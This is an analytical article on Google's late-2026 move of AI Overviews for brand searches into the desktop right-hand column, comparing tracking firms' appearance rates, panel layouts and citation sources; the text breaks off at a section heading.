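# Google's move of AI Overviews for brand searches to the right-hand column

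## Brand searches, knowledge panels and AI Overviews

An AI Overview is a summary on Google's search results page, written by Google's AI model, with links to sources. At the end of October 2026, people who track search results professionally noticed that desktop searches for many company names now showed this summary in the right-hand column, where Google had long put a knowledge panel, its box of facts about a company, person or thing. The search marketer David McSweeney posted about the change on X on 31 October, and Chris Long did so a couple of days later. On 2 November, Schwartz (2026) published screenshots for Apple, Zillow, Coca-Cola and a few others in *Google AI Overviews For Brands Move To Right Column*, a report for the trade news site Search Engine Roundtable. Google has not announced the change.

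The starting date is therefore somewhat uncertain. McSweeney said he might have missed the layout earlier, and added that some overviews appeared further down the page instead. The next day, Rijo (2026) noted in *Google moves AI Overviews for brand searches out of the main results* that Google had not said whether the change was a test or permanent, and that every published example showed results for the United States. A month later, Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google AI Overviews For Brands & Its Reputation Management Issue* that overviews for brand names "almost always" appeared on the right.

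### Brand searches

A brand search is any search that contains a brand's name, such as "apple customer service". A bare-name search is a brand search that consists of the name alone, such as "apple". Companies count on both because the person searching has mostly settled on them and usually wants their website, whereas someone who searches for "running shoes" could end up at any of a dozen shops. Search marketers call a search meant to reach a particular site a navigational search, and companies tend to be sensitive about anything Google puts between the searcher and their site.

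A summary could be more useful when a search adds other words to the brand name. Someone who types "apple customer service" wants a phone number or opening hours, which a few lines of text can supply. It is less obvious what a summary would add for someone who types only "apple", since that person probably wants apple.com.

Google's behaviour used to follow that line fairly closely. An earlier Search Engine Roundtable article, *Google AI Overviews For Branded & Navigational Queries*, described an overview for the software company HubSpot as an outlier and "maybe even a bug". Mark Traphagen of seoClarity, a search-data firm, then checked a list of brands in the firm's records and found overviews only for searches that added something to the name, not for any name alone. The article's concern was that a company cannot know what an overview will contain, and that it might mention competitors.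 By 30 September 2026, overviews for brand names alone had become common. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Overviews Showing For Many Large Brand Names*, saw them for almost every large brand, and Southern (2026), in *AI Overviews Have Spread To Most Big-Brand Searches*, reported tracking data consistent with this. These overviews were therefore still recent when Google moved them.

### The two columns

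On desktop, Google ranks websites in a main column on the left of the results page. It generally uses the narrower right-hand column for one block of material about the subject of the search. In the new Apple layout that Rijo describes, the main column opens with apple.com and its sitelinks (links to parts of the site, such as the iPhone page and the store), while the AI Overview appears on the right, mixed in with shopping details and rows of facts. Such overviews previously appeared at the top or in the middle of the main column.

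A phone screen has room for only one column, so the move concerns desktop results.

### Knowledge panels

Google has put knowledge panels in the right-hand column since 2012. On 16 May of that year Amit Singhal, who then ran Google's search division, introduced the database behind them in a blog post subtitled "Things, Not Strings". A search engine that works only with strings of characters looks for pages containing the letters "apple", while one that works with things has separate entries for Apple the company and the fruit, and can attach different facts to each. The Knowledge Graph is the collection of these entries and the links between them, such as those connecting Apple to its head office in Cupertino and to its three founders. Google compares it to "a giant virtual encyclopedia of facts".

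A knowledge panel appears when someone searches for an entity, which is Google's term in its help page *About knowledge panels* for a person, place, organisation or thing in the Knowledge Graph. Google's software assembles the panel automatically from sources across the web, and Google may add data from specialist partners for subjects such as films and music. An entity gets a panel once there is enough information about it on the open web, according to another Google help page.

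A knowledge panel's contents vary with the subject. Search Engine Journal, summarising Google's account, lists a title and a short summary first, usually accompanied by pictures, a longer description, key facts and a link to the official website. For a company, the key facts are details such as its founders, chief executive and customer service number.

Companies had mixed feelings about these boxes too. A guide for merchants from the e-commerce firm Shopify, which uses the company's own name as the example search, asks why anyone would click through to a website after reading the answer on Google's page, but then recommends panels as a way to build brand awareness. The complaint that Google answers the question and keeps the visitor therefore isn't limited to AI, although AI has made it much stronger.

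### How Google produces an AI Overview

AI Overviews began in May 2023 as an opt-in experiment called Search Generative Experience. Google renamed the feature and launched it to users in the United States in May 2024, according to PPC Land, Rijo's trade publication. The launch went badly at first. One overview suggested using glue to keep cheese on pizza, an idea from an old forum post. Google acknowledged "odd and erroneous overviews" in *AI Overviews*, a blog post from the end of that month, and said there were also a very large number of faked screenshots. Liz Reid, then head of Search, blamed misread queries and a shortage of good pages on some subjects. Google still expanded the feature, to 200 countries by May 2025 and to France in July 2026.

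Google's systems determine whether to show an AI Overview before generating one. According to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), the overview has to add something beyond the ordinary results, and Google has to have high confidence in its quality. The systems aim not to show overviews on highly sensitive or dangerous topics, and may also withhold them on breaking news. Google was blunter in *AI features and your website*, an older page for site owners, where it wrote that overviews appear only when they are "additive to classic Search", and so "often don't trigger". The guide that replaced that page omits the sentence. Google's help page for ordinary users still has a softer version, that an overview appears when generative AI "can be especially helpful".

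Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), of Washington University in St. Louis, note in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* that Google doesn't publish its criteria or thresholds for showing overviews, so researchers have to run searches and count how often overviews appear. They ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026. Overviews appeared on 64.7% of the searches phrased as questions and 9.5% of the rest. That fits Google's description of overviews as a tool for complicated questions. A company name on its own isn't a complicated question, so the spread of overviews to brand searches is harder to reconcile with that description.

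Once the systems have settled on showing an overview, the work runs in a definite order. Google set it out in November 2026 in Google's *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, a documentation page that Schwartz (2026), in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews & AI Mode*, quotes step by step:

1. The system takes the ranked results for the search as typed, checks that they are relevant, and passes snippets (short extracts) from those pages to the model.
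2. The model may run one or more related searches of its own, which Google calls query fan-out.
3. The model writes its response from the pages that these searches have found, then cites and links to pages that support it.
4. Google's systems choose which of the supporting links to display and in what form, weighing relevance and quality against a clear layout and a varied set of sources.

Google's current guide for site owners illustrates the second step with the example of someone who asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds. The model might also search for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to prevent them. Google has not published an equivalent example for a company name, but reasonable guesses for the additional searches include its products, leadership, recent news and customer opinion.

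The model is a version of Gemini, Google's family of AI models, customised for Search. It works alongside the ranking systems and the Knowledge Graph, the database behind the old panels. Engineers call the general method retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding, which means the model draws on documents fetched for each search as well as its training data. In its commentary on Google's guide, the search-data firm DemandSphere stresses that there is no separate AI index, so Overviews and ordinary results draw on the same pages.

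Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the websites cited in AI Overviews were missing from the first page of results for the same search. They take this as a sign that Google uses different mechanisms to choose overview sources and to rank results. Fan-out might explain much of the difference, since a page that ranks well for a related search such as "how to prevent weeds in lawn" may not rank at all for the question the person typed.

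### Stored facts and new prose

A knowledge panel mostly displays facts that Google has already stored, while an AI Overview is newly written prose, which can vary each time even if the facts haven't changed. It also differs from Google's older featured snippets, which copy a passage word for word from a single page. In the screenshots that Rijo compares, the earlier overview called Apple "a major American technology company" and the later one "a multinational technology company". That difference probably doesn't matter to Apple, but the tone and the choice of what to mention can vary too. In the December article on reputation, Schwartz describes overviews that mention "mixed opinions" about a company, criticism of it, or recent bad news, none of which would fit in a knowledge panel's factual rows, such as the one for founders' names.

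A mistake in a knowledge panel is typically a bad entry, such as the wrong chief executive, that someone can point to. Mistakes in an AI Overview can be harder to spot and trace because they may lie in how the model has paraphrased or combined its sources. Google wrote in the 2025 document that overviews generally do not "hallucinate", or invent things, in the way that other AI products might, but its help page tells users that overviews "can and will make mistakes". The same page classes them as a core feature of Search, "like knowledge panels", that users cannot turn off, although a Web filter on the results page shows only text links.

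Xu and colleagues split the AI Overviews they had collected into 98,020 claims and compared each with the pages cited for it. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. About 4% conflicted with the source, and the other 7% were absent from the text the researchers could retrieve. An unsupported claim may still be true, so this is not an error rate. The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) describes a more direct test of accuracy, in which the AI company Oumi checked answers to 4,326 searches. Oumi found 85% of them accurate in October, when Gemini 2 handled the hardest questions, and 91% in February, after Google had moved to Gemini 3. Neither study looked specifically at company names, and Google has since changed the model again, with a Gemini 4 update to Search in November 2026.

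### Who does the measuring

Most of the numbers on AI Overviews come from firms that sell search-tracking tools, including Ahrefs, SE Ranking, DemandSphere and Semrush. These firms run searches in bulk, record what Google shows, and charge companies for access to the records. They have more data than most academics could collect, but findings such as "overviews have spread" or "overviews are taking your clicks" also give companies a reason to buy the firms' products. Semrush's *Google publishes guide to optimizing for generative AI search* (2026), a short news item, appears on the same page as an advertisement for a toolkit that lets companies "see how AI platforms talk about you". SE Ranking's *Google's AI Overviews*, published on the firm's blog, reports that overviews appeared in 14% of shopping searches by March 2026, 5.6 times the level of November 2024.

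Figures like these may well be right, and a tracking firm's commercial interest is more likely to affect which searches it includes and which result it puts in the headline. A list of a hundred famous brands can give a very different rate from a list of small local businesses, and results can also differ by country, device and month. The most widely quoted figure on brand names, Ahrefs' count of overviews on 63 names out of 100, dates from before the move, so it does not describe the right-hand column. Google also has an interest in overviews looking accurate and useful. Xu and colleagues have no tracking tool to sell, but they sampled trending searches rather than brand names, for which the tracking firms' figures are often the only ones available.

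## How often Google shows an AI Overview for a brand name

Until the summer of 2026, Google rarely showed an AI Overview when someone searched for only a company's name. By the end of September, it showed one for most large brand names in the United States. Several people and firms counted overviews around that time, and their published rates for brand names range from 63% to 93%.

### Low rates up to 2025

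The AI Overview that Google showed for HubSpot in September 2024 caused alarm because overviews for brand names were so rare. Victor Pan of HubSpot noticed it and posted about it on X. Search Engine Roundtable then searched for dozens of other company names, including Salesforce, Zendesk, Pipedrive and others in or near HubSpot's line of business, and got no overview for any of them. Traphagen's check of seoClarity's records also suggested that such overviews were rare.

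An undated *Case Study* by the marketing agency Seer Interactive reports data for one client, a provider of digital services. Overviews appeared on 55 of 1,122 searches containing the client's brand (4.9%) and on 2,209 of 17,855 other searches (12.4%). A second analysis of the data, covering 30 brand terms and 4,151 other terms, gave rates of 4.2% and 16.9%. Because Google rarely showed overviews for brand searches, Seer advised the client to encourage more people to search for it by name, which was sensible at the time but looks less safe now.

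A count much larger than one client's gave a similar result. Ahrefs' *What Triggers AI Overviews?* (2025) covers 146 million desktop results pages from September 2025. Overviews appeared on 13.1% of the 54.2 million brand searches and 24.9% of the 92.0 million other searches. Short searches had low rates in general, at 9.5% for one word and 9.9% for two, compared with 46.4% for seven or more. Company names are usually one or two words, so length may explain some of the gap between brand searches and the rest.

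The rate was lowest of all for navigational searches. Ahrefs counted overviews on 26,413 of about 2.9 million such searches, or 0.9%. (A sentence in the article gives 0.09%, which doesn't match the article's own table.)

Semrush's figure for navigational searches rose from 0.84% in October 2024 to 10.33%, and Semrush warned that "even branded traffic is at risk". It is not entirely clear whether these percentages are the share of navigational searches that showed an overview or the share of all overviews that appeared on navigational searches. Semrush's heading refers to the intent of keywords that trigger an overview, so I would be wary of quoting 10.33% as an appearance rate.

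Ahrefs published both quantities for September 2025, and navigational searches accounted for 0.1% of the overviews in its data. The two firms' figures differ widely on either reading, perhaps because the firms classify searches by intent differently.

### The rise between July and September 2026

Ryan Law of Ahrefs published the best-known study of the change, "AI Overviews Currently Appear for 83% of Branded Searches", on 2 October 2026. *ブランド検索の83%にAIによる概要、Ahrefs調査は米国・デスクトップ* (日高, 2026), an article for a Japanese marketing company, describes the study in detail and specifies in its title that the 83% applies to US desktop searches. 日高 warns readers not to confuse the study's sample of all searches containing a brand with its sample of bare brand names.

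The larger sample consists of 232.8 million results pages that Ahrefs collected from US desktop searches between July and September. About 92.5 million of these were for keywords containing a brand name. The monthly averages rose for brand searches and other searches alike, but brand searches nearly caught up:

| Month (2026) | Brand searches with an overview | Other searches with an overview | Gap in percentage points |
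|---|---|---|---|
| July | 61.3% | 73.5% | 12.2 |
| August | 65.1% | 74.7% | 9.6 |
| September | 73.3% | 78.3% | 5.0 |

The 83% in the headline is the rounded rate for 29 September (82.91%). The average for the month was almost ten percentage points lower. 日高 notes that Law's article leaves out details that could affect the result: how Ahrefs decided which keywords were branded, whether its crawler used a logged-in Google account, and where in the United States the searches came from.

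Only a year earlier, Ahrefs had put the figure for brand searches at 13.1%. The older study counted keywords in the firm's database and the newer one counted crawls of US results, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but the difference in method is unlikely to account for a rise of 60 points. Google was showing more overviews for nearly every kind of search, and brand searches were late to that expansion. Semrush's *AI Overviews have nearly doubled across five commercial search modifiers* reports a rise from 46% to 88% for searches that include words related to reviews, prices, comparisons and similar topics. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews now hit 88% of tracked commercial keywords, Semrush finds*, reports that the figure for review searches alone rose from 30.14% to 89.04% in 12 months.

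The change came later still for searches containing only a brand name. Ahrefs ran 14 weekly searches for each of 100 names from Best Global Brands 2025, a ranking by the consultancy Interbrand. Five of the 98 valid results showed an overview on 1 July, and 63 of 100 did on 30 September.

In July, Google was already showing overviews on about 61% of searches that contained a brand, but on only about 5% of searches for a famous name by itself. Overviews had become normal well before then for searches like "apple customer service", but they were still rare for "apple" alone. That distinction broke down over the next three months.

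DemandSphere's *AI Overviews on branded queries tripled in September* (2026) dates the increase to 27 September. The firm tracks branded keywords daily, and overviews appeared on about 27% of them for most of the month. The rate reached 90.5% on the 27th and stayed above 80% after that. Google probably changed a setting, since neither the web nor people's search habits change that quickly.

Ahrefs' large sample suggests a more gradual rise for brand searches as a whole. If the rate had stayed at August's 65.1% through 26 September and then jumped to 82.9%, the September average would have been about 67.5%, assuming Ahrefs crawled evenly through the month. The actual average was 73.3%, so a good part of the rise must have come before the 27th. The two firms' data would be consistent if overviews spread steadily across longer brand searches during September and then appeared for many bare names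 all at once. DemandSphere's starting rate of 27% would fit a mixture of bare names and longer searches, though a different choice of brands could also produce it.

### Two further counts of brand names

At the end of September, Chris Long, a co-founder of the marketing firm Nectiv, searched for 100 large companies and found AI Overviews for 93 of them, including Reddit, Amazon, Adobe and Salesforce. Salesforce was one of the names that had produced no overview two years earlier. Schwartz, who reported Long's result on 30 September, also tried several names and saw much the same, except that Google showed no overview for its own name or for news publications. Long later posted about the move to the right-hand column.

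The result prompted SE Ranking to run a larger test. According to Deda (2026), in *AI Overviews Appear on 82.5% of US Brand Searches [Study]*, the firm searched for 1,000 brand keywords in the United States three times each. Overviews appeared for 827 keywords in two of the runs and 820 in the other, an average of 82.5%.

The total number of names with an overview hardly changed between runs, but the results for some individual names did. Overviews appeared in all three runs for 756 names, in none for 130, and in only some for the other 114. The totals imply that 92 of these had an overview in two runs and 22 in one. A company that checks its own name once could therefore get a misleading answer, although for most names a second check would give the same result.

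The results were much steadier across runs than chance would produce. If Google had shown overviews on a random 82.5% of searches, only about 56% of names would have had one in all three runs (0.825 × 0.825 × 0.825), and only about five of the thousand names would have had none. In fact, 75.6% had one in all three runs and 130 names had none. Something about each name, or about the pages Google finds for it, seems to determine most of the time whether an overview appears. The choice of names can therefore greatly affect the rate a study reports.

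The rate also varies widely by country. Deda reports a rate of 40.4% for brand names in Germany, about half the American rate, with an especially large gap in some industries. Law's headline of 83% omits the country and the device. 日高 advises Japanese companies to keep their own records of searches in Japanese and on phones, because Ahrefs measured neither.

### Why Ahrefs found 63 and Long found 93

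Ahrefs and Long each searched for about a hundred company names, probably within days of each other, and got results 30 points apart. Small samples do vary by chance, so it is worth checking how much. A common method is the 95% Wilson interval. For an observed rate p̂ in n searches, the interval contains every true rate p for which

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The interval contains the true rates that could plausibly have produced the observed count. It runs from about 53% to 72% for 63 out of 100, and from about 86% to 97% for 93 out of 100, so the two intervals are well apart. If the true rate were 80%, for example, a random sample of 100 names would almost never produce as few as 63 overviews or as many as 93.

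But neither list is a random sample of brands. Interbrand ranks brands by estimated financial value, and Long picked large companies. The intervals make chance an unlikely explanation for the gap, but they can't be used to estimate the rate for brands in general. It is more useful to ask how the two lists differ.

Fame could explain the difference. In SE Ranking's test, overviews appeared for 85.2% of names with fewer than 50,000 US searches but only 63.3% of names with more than a million, according to Deda. Interbrand's list consists of some of the most famous names in the world, and Ahrefs' 63% is almost exactly the rate SE Ranking found for the most searched names. The match may be slightly closer than fame would predict, because Interbrand measures value worldwide. Its list includes European insurers and luxury houses that Americans search for much less often, and those names should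 have raised the rate somewhat.

Fame does less to explain Long's figure of 93. If every name on Long's list had fewer than 50,000 searches and every name on Ahrefs' list had more than a million, SE Ranking's data would predict about 85 overviews for Long and about 63 for Ahrefs. Even that extreme case would account for 22 of the 30 points between their results. The real lists were much more alike, since Long's included Amazon and Reddit. If half of Long's names had more than a million searches and half had fewer than 50,000, the prediction would be about 74.

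So brand size probably explains why Ahrefs' rate was lower than SE Ranking's, but something else must have raised Long's. The type of company could matter, since the four examples above are all technology or internet businesses, whereas Interbrand's list has plenty of carmakers, banks and fashion labels. The day of the test could matter too. DemandSphere's rate rose from 27% to 90.5% and then settled above 80%, all in late September, so a test near the peak would give a higher rate than one a few days later.

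The rates may also differ because each source detected overviews differently. SE Ranking's average of 82.5% rises to 87.0% if a name counts when an overview appears in any of the three runs, so a person who searches again after seeing no overview will get a higher rate than a crawler that checks once. Ahrefs found 48 of its 63 overviews at the top of the results, while Schwartz had to scroll down to find most of those in the September screenshots. If Ahrefs' crawler missed some overviews further down the page, that would explain both the low count and the high positions. This is a guess, and positions could differ between the two lists of names for other reasons.

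For an ordinary American company, SE Ranking's 82.5% is the best guide to the rate in October. It comes from ten times as many names as either of the other counts, includes little-known brands, and is based on three runs. The same Wilson method gives a margin of error of only two or three percentage points in each direction, though SE Ranking's names may not be typical of all brands either. For a household name, a rate between 60% and 70% is more plausible than one above 90%.

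### After the move

All these counts predate the reports of the new layout. SE Ranking published the latest count on 22 October, nine days before McSweeney's post. Nobody appears to have published another since. On 2 November Schwartz wrote that Google had moved the overviews for "many" brand-related keywords, and a month later he wrote that overviews for brand names appeared "often". Both statements are a close observer's impressions and are not based on a list of names.

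The screenshots suggest that Google has extended overviews to some of the names that lacked them at the end of September. At that time, the exceptions were Google's own name and those of news publications. By 2 November, as Rijo describes, searches for "google" and for Search Engine Roundtable, a news publication, both produced an overview in the right-hand column. Two names are too few to establish a new rate.

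Anyone who repeats the counts will have to check the right-hand column as well as the main one. A crawler that looks only in the main column would miss the overviews on the right, so the measured appearance rate could fall when Google had only moved them.

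## The new layout, part by part

Before the move, AI Overviews for company names appeared in the main column, but accounts differ on how far down. On 30 September, Schwartz wrote that most appeared below the company's own result. Ahrefs checked its 100 brand names the same day. According to 日高, 48 of the 63 overviews Ahrefs found (76.2%) were in first position, and the mean position was 1.49.

The move's effect on a company depends on where the overview used to appear. If it sat above the company's own link, that link is now back at the top of the page. If it was already further down, the link was already at the top, and the main change is in the right-hand column.

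### Positions in September

Schwartz published nine screenshots of overviews in the main column. Adobe's was at the top of the page, while those for Wikipedia, Reddit, Amazon, Samsung, Motorola, Yahoo, Apple and the bottled water brand Poland Spring were further down. He picked these to illustrate his point, so eight out of nine isn't a measure of how often overviews appear further down. But he had tried several names the day before, and "most" was his impression of the examples he had seen.

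Ahrefs' own figures also put 15 of 63 overviews lower on the page. The mean position of all 63 was 1.49, so their positions add up to about 94. The 48 in first position account for 48 of that total, which leaves about 46 for the other 15, an average of about third position.

Overviews outside first position are normally much rarer, according to Ahrefs' *8.64% of AI Overviews Appear Outside Position #1*, which covers 10 million results pages with overviews. For brand names, 23.8% of overviews appeared outside first position, nearly three times the overall share. Schwartz and Ahrefs both found evidence that Google tended to put overviews lower for brand names than for other searches, but they disagree about how often.

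If Ahrefs' crawler missed some overviews further down the page, the true share in first position would be smaller, but that can't explain the whole difference. Long found overviews for 93 of 100 names. Even if Ahrefs had missed 30 overviews, all of them low on the page, 48 of 93 would still have been in first position, just over half.

"Position" may also mean different things, because each tracking tool numbers the blocks on a page by its own rules. If Ahrefs numbers overviews separately from ordinary links, an overview could count as first even with the company's own link above it. That would remove most of the conflict, but it is only a guess about Ahrefs' method.

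The choice of brands could also matter. Schwartz's examples are mostly technology and internet companies, and Google may have treated banks or carmakers differently. Apple, Amazon and Samsung are all near the top of Interbrand's list, but their overviews could all be among the 15 that Ahrefs found lower down. So the two accounts could agree on every brand they share and still give opposite impressions of what was typical.

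### How people noticed the move

McSweeney and Long, the first two people known to have posted about the new layout, described it differently. In a post of 31 October, which Schwartz reproduces, McSweeney wrote that the overview was now "generally in a right panel on desktop". He also mentioned "some other variations", so Google was probably showing more than one arrangement at the time. Long wrote that Google was showing AI Overviews in the right-hand column "instead of" the knowledge panel.

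In the headline of his 2 November report, Schwartz describes the change as overviews moving, but he also writes that Google is essentially replacing the knowledge panels for brands. Both descriptions are partly right, because the new panel contains material from each of the older features.

Google had tried similar designs before. The first known sighting was a year and a half earlier, when a user named Jamie posted screenshots of an overview in the right-hand column. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Tests AI Overviews On Right Hand Side (Local?)* (1 May 2025) covered the screenshots and raised the possibility that the design was for local searches, such as those for nearby shops or restaurants, where Google shows a panel about a business.

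A second design appeared four months later. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Tests AI Overview With Knowledge Panel* (2025), from 1 September, describes a version that the search consultant Brodie Clark found. It combined an overview with features of a knowledge panel and stacked the cards on its right side instead of listing them. The brand panels of 2026 also mix the two features, but this version didn't have their "AI Overview" label.

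Search Engine Roundtable could not reproduce either design, even after trying many browsers and sessions for the first design. This is typical when Google tests something on a small share of users.

The closest earlier example came five weeks before McSweeney's post. In *Google Testing Hotel AI Overviews On Side Panel*, Schwartz (2026) reported on 24 September that Lluc Penycate had seen hotel overviews below the hotel's knowledge panel, at the bottom right of the page. Schwartz still saw the overview at the top. He thought the test might be related to the overviews Google had begun showing inside its local business panels.

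In the hotel test, the knowledge panel stayed where it was and the overview came after it. In brand searches, Google put the "AI Overview" label on the panel itself. Google may have developed one design from the other, but it hasn't said so, and hotel searches have their own layout with prices and booking links.

### The Apple page

A search for "apple" is the best-documented example, because Schwartz published screenshots from before and after the move and Rijo describes both in detail. In the new layout, apple.com and its sitelinks are at the top of the main column, and the right-hand column has a single panel with these parts, from top to bottom:

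| Part | Contents for Apple | Closest older feature |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "AI Overview" | AI Overview |
| Title | The company's name | Knowledge panel |
| Store rating | 4.6 from 12,000 reviews, with a "Top Quality Store" badge | Shopping details |
| Pictures | Product images | Knowledge panel |
| Terms of sale | Free delivery on most purchases, free returns within 14 days, payment options including PayPal | Shopping details |
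| Button | A link to www.apple.com | Knowledge panel |
| Description | A few lines of generated text, with a "Show more" button | AI Overview |
| Fact rows | A customer service number and the three founders | Knowledge panel |

Most of this resembles the old knowledge panel with a new label, since all the usual parts are still there in some form. Rijo thinks the shopping details also come from the old panel. The clearest change is that a model now writes the description.

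At first, the panel shows only the start of that description, which identifies Apple as a multinational technology company with its headquarters in Cupertino and breaks off after "designs and manufactures consumer". The product pictures indicate what Apple makes, but a reader has to click "Show more" to read about it. Until then, the panel shows more about delivery and returns than about the company.

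The "AI Overview" label is at the top of the whole panel, so a reader can't easily tell which parts a model wrote. A model clearly wrote the description, but the store rating and returns policy look like stored data that didn't need a model to write it. The fact rows probably come from the Knowledge Graph, as in the old panels, though a model could also have extracted them from web pages.

The earlier overview was more like a short article. It had a "Company Overview" section that gave 1976 as the founding year and named John Ternus as chief executive, citing Bloomberg. Rijo lists neither fact among the parts of the new panel, though the expanded text may include them. Rijo writes that the content has been "compressed, moved sideways and merged" with the data that used to belong to the knowledge panel.

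Rijo's summary of the change is fair, but he wrongly places the earlier overview at the top of the main column, directly under the search box. The screenshot comes from Schwartz's September article and is one of seven that Schwartz says he scrolled down to take. Google's search box stays at the top of the window during scrolling, so an overview halfway down the page can appear to come first.

Apple's own link was therefore probably above the overview already. The caption of Rijo's article describes Google as "handing Apple and Zillow sites the top spot", which overstates Apple's gain. The description might be true of Zillow, but Schwartz published no earlier screenshot to compare. It would also be true of Adobe, whose overview was at the top in September, if that overview has since moved.

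### Zillow, Coca-Cola, Google and Search Engine Roundtable

Panels for other brands have the same general structure, but their contents depend on what kind of thing Google takes the name to mean. A search for "zillow" shows zillow.com at the top of the main column and a panel on the right with the description "Real estate company". The panel's fact rows are mostly about who runs the business. They list Jeremy Wacksman, who became chief executive in August 2024, two presidents (Susan Daimler and Lloyd Frink) and the founders, Frink and Rich Barton. Rijo describes no store rating or delivery terms for Zillow, which does not deliver goods.

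For "coca cola", the panel is about the drink. Its subtitle is "Carbonated soft drinks", and the generated text, which cites Wikipedia, covers the drink's invention by the pharmacist John Stith Pemberton in Atlanta in 1886. A separate row gives the exact date, 8 May 1886, and cites the Library of Congress website. That is reasonable for someone curious about the drink, but an investor or a job applicant would want information about the Coca-Cola Company, such as its chief executive and head office.

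The Coca-Cola text also describes the drink as "globally iconic", which sounds more like an advertisement than an encyclopedia. The corresponding line for Apple is plainer. Only a few words are visible before the "Show more" button, so a single adjective makes up a larger part of the description than it would in a full-length overview.

When Schwartz listed Google's own name and news publications as September's exceptions, he added "for now". Google's name stopped being an exception within about a month. The new panel for "google" describes Google LLC as a "multinational technology corporation", much the same phrase as in Apple's panel. Schwartz also found a panel for his own publication, Search Engine Roundtable.

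It isn't clear why Google added these names. Google may have been more willing to show an overview for them once the overview no longer interrupted the list of websites. It is also possible that the general expansion of overviews reached them in October and the timing was a coincidence. One trade publication is also weak evidence about news outlets in general, since a national newspaper is a much more sensitive subject for a generated summary.

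### How far the new layout extends

Schwartz wrote in November that Google had moved the overviews for "many" brand-related searches, so an unknown number stayed where they were. McSweeney had seen some further down the page. All five searches in Schwartz's report are brand names alone, so they don't show where Google now puts the overview for a longer brand search such as "apple customer service". Longer searches often ask for a specific answer, which Google might have more reason to keep in the main column.

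The published examples also don't include a phone screenshot for a brand search. On a phone, Google has to fit the same parts into a single column, so an overview at the top could push the company's link out of sight. One of Penycate's screenshots of the hotel test is from a phone, and it shows the overview below the hotel's panel. Google could use a similar order for brands, but a hotel test is weak evidence of that.

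There is also no evidence from outside the United States. Google may have extended the layout to other countries without anyone reporting it. In Germany, the layout would affect fewer searches, since Deda found overviews for only about four in ten brand names there.

The new layout looks like a general release for desktop users in the United States, although Google has not announced it. It was still the usual layout when Schwartz wrote about brand overviews on 2 December, so it has lasted longer than a brief experiment would. Three people reported it within three days in the autumn, whereas Search Engine Roundtable could not reproduce either design from 2025. There are no reports of a reversal.

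### First reactions

The first reactions were mostly favourable. McSweeney wrote that if the layout was a change, it was "a good one". Schwartz thought it worked "much better" than having the overview in the main results. He had already been less bothered by an overview halfway down the page than by one above the company's own link, and had suspected that most of his readers would prefer the hotel overviews at the bottom.

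McSweeney, Schwartz and many of Schwartz's readers work in search marketing, where people tend to judge a results page by how prominent a company's website is. By that standard, the new layout is an obvious improvement wherever the overview used to come first. Someone using Google to learn about a company might judge it differently. The overview now shows less text at first and is further from where most people start reading, but it is next to the phone number and other facts they may want.

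Schwartz's one reservation was his doubt that an AI model would describe a brand as well as the company's own website does. The comparison is a little unfair, because companies didn't write the descriptions in the old panels either, and their websites are still in the main column. The old panel's description is a better comparison. It was less likely to change from one search to the next or to include criticism.

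Long had raised a similar concern in October, before the move. He told Deda that marketers had thought of brand searches as "fully safe ground", but that searchers could now form an impression of a company from Google's AI before they clicked on its site. Negative reviews could appear in the summary, and competitors could influence it. Moving the summary to the right-hand column makes it less prominent, but doesn't address either problem.

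By December, some overviews for brands had a section on the company's reputation. The search marketer Jonas Sickler said Google had been showing these sections more often, and they tended to highlight unfavourable material after a surge of bad press or customer complaints. Schwartz's article has examples for Zara, Lululemon, Google and Search Engine Roundtable itself. He recalled that the early overviews had been "overly positive" and wondered whether the models had become confident enough to include less flattering information.

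A company would not usually put such a section on its own website, so the overview does a worse job by Schwartz's standard. But a shopper deciding whether to order from an unfamiliar store might find an accurate summary of recent complaints more useful than the company's account of itself.

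## Where the text comes from and who can correct it

Google's model writes a company's description from pages that Google has found, so the choice of pages largely determines what a reader learns. For famous brands, Wikipedia is the most common source apart from the company's own website. Ahrefs and SE Ranking both counted citations shortly before Google moved the overviews to the right-hand column. Nobody appears to have repeated either count for the new panel, which has less text and may cite fewer pages.

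### The most common sources

Ahrefs examined the citations in 57 overviews for its list of famous names, leaving out the website of the brand in question. According to 日高, these outside sites appeared most often:

| Outside site | Share of overviews that cite it | Number of overviews (of 57) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 71.9% | 41 |
| YouTube | 38.6% | 22 |
| LinkedIn | 22.8% | 13 |
| Yahoo Finance | 15.8% | 9 |
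| Facebook | 10.5% | 6 |

SE Ranking counted individual links. Deda reports that 33.8% of all citations went to brands' own websites, 18.1% to social and video platforms (mostly YouTube), and 4% to app store listings. Review sites and Google Business Profiles, the entries that businesses manage on Google Search and Maps, received 2.7% each. Everything else, such as encyclopedias and news sites, received almost 39%.

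The two sets of percentages have different denominators. Ahrefs divided by the number of overviews, and since one overview can cite several sites, the five shares in the table add up to about 160%. SE Ranking divided by the number of citations, so its shares can't total more than 100%. Suppose an overview has ten links, four of them to the company's website and one to Wikipedia. Ahrefs would count that overview once for each site, while SE Ranking would count four links for the company's website and one for Wikipedia. The 71.9% and 33.8% figures therefore don't show that Wikipedia matters twice as much as the company's website.

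Wikipedia has articles on nearly all the companies in Interbrand's ranking but not on most small businesses, so its share is probably lower for an ordinary company.

Overviews on other subjects draw on a different mix of sites. *The 50 Most-Cited Websites in Google AI Overviews* (Ong, 2026) ranks sites by their share of citations among the top 50. YouTube leads with 24.5%, then Reddit with 18.1% and Facebook with 12.4%. Wikipedia isn't in Ong's top three, and Reddit isn't among the top five outside sites for famous brands. Descriptions of well-known companies seem to rely more on reference material and less on forum posts, which should reassure companies worried about anonymous complaints.

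Deda combines several of SE Ranking's categories to conclude that 61% of citations come from platforms that brands "manage or take part in". That is a generous definition of influence, since a company can upload videos to YouTube but can't edit a critic's, and can reply to a bad review but not change it. The share from sources that brands manage directly is 40.5%. Medill Spiegel Research Center's *Google AI Overviews Decoded* gives a similar figure of 47% for brand-controlled sources, from a small test of several kinds of search in four industries. By either figure, most links go to pages that others control.

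### Which of a company's own pages Google cites

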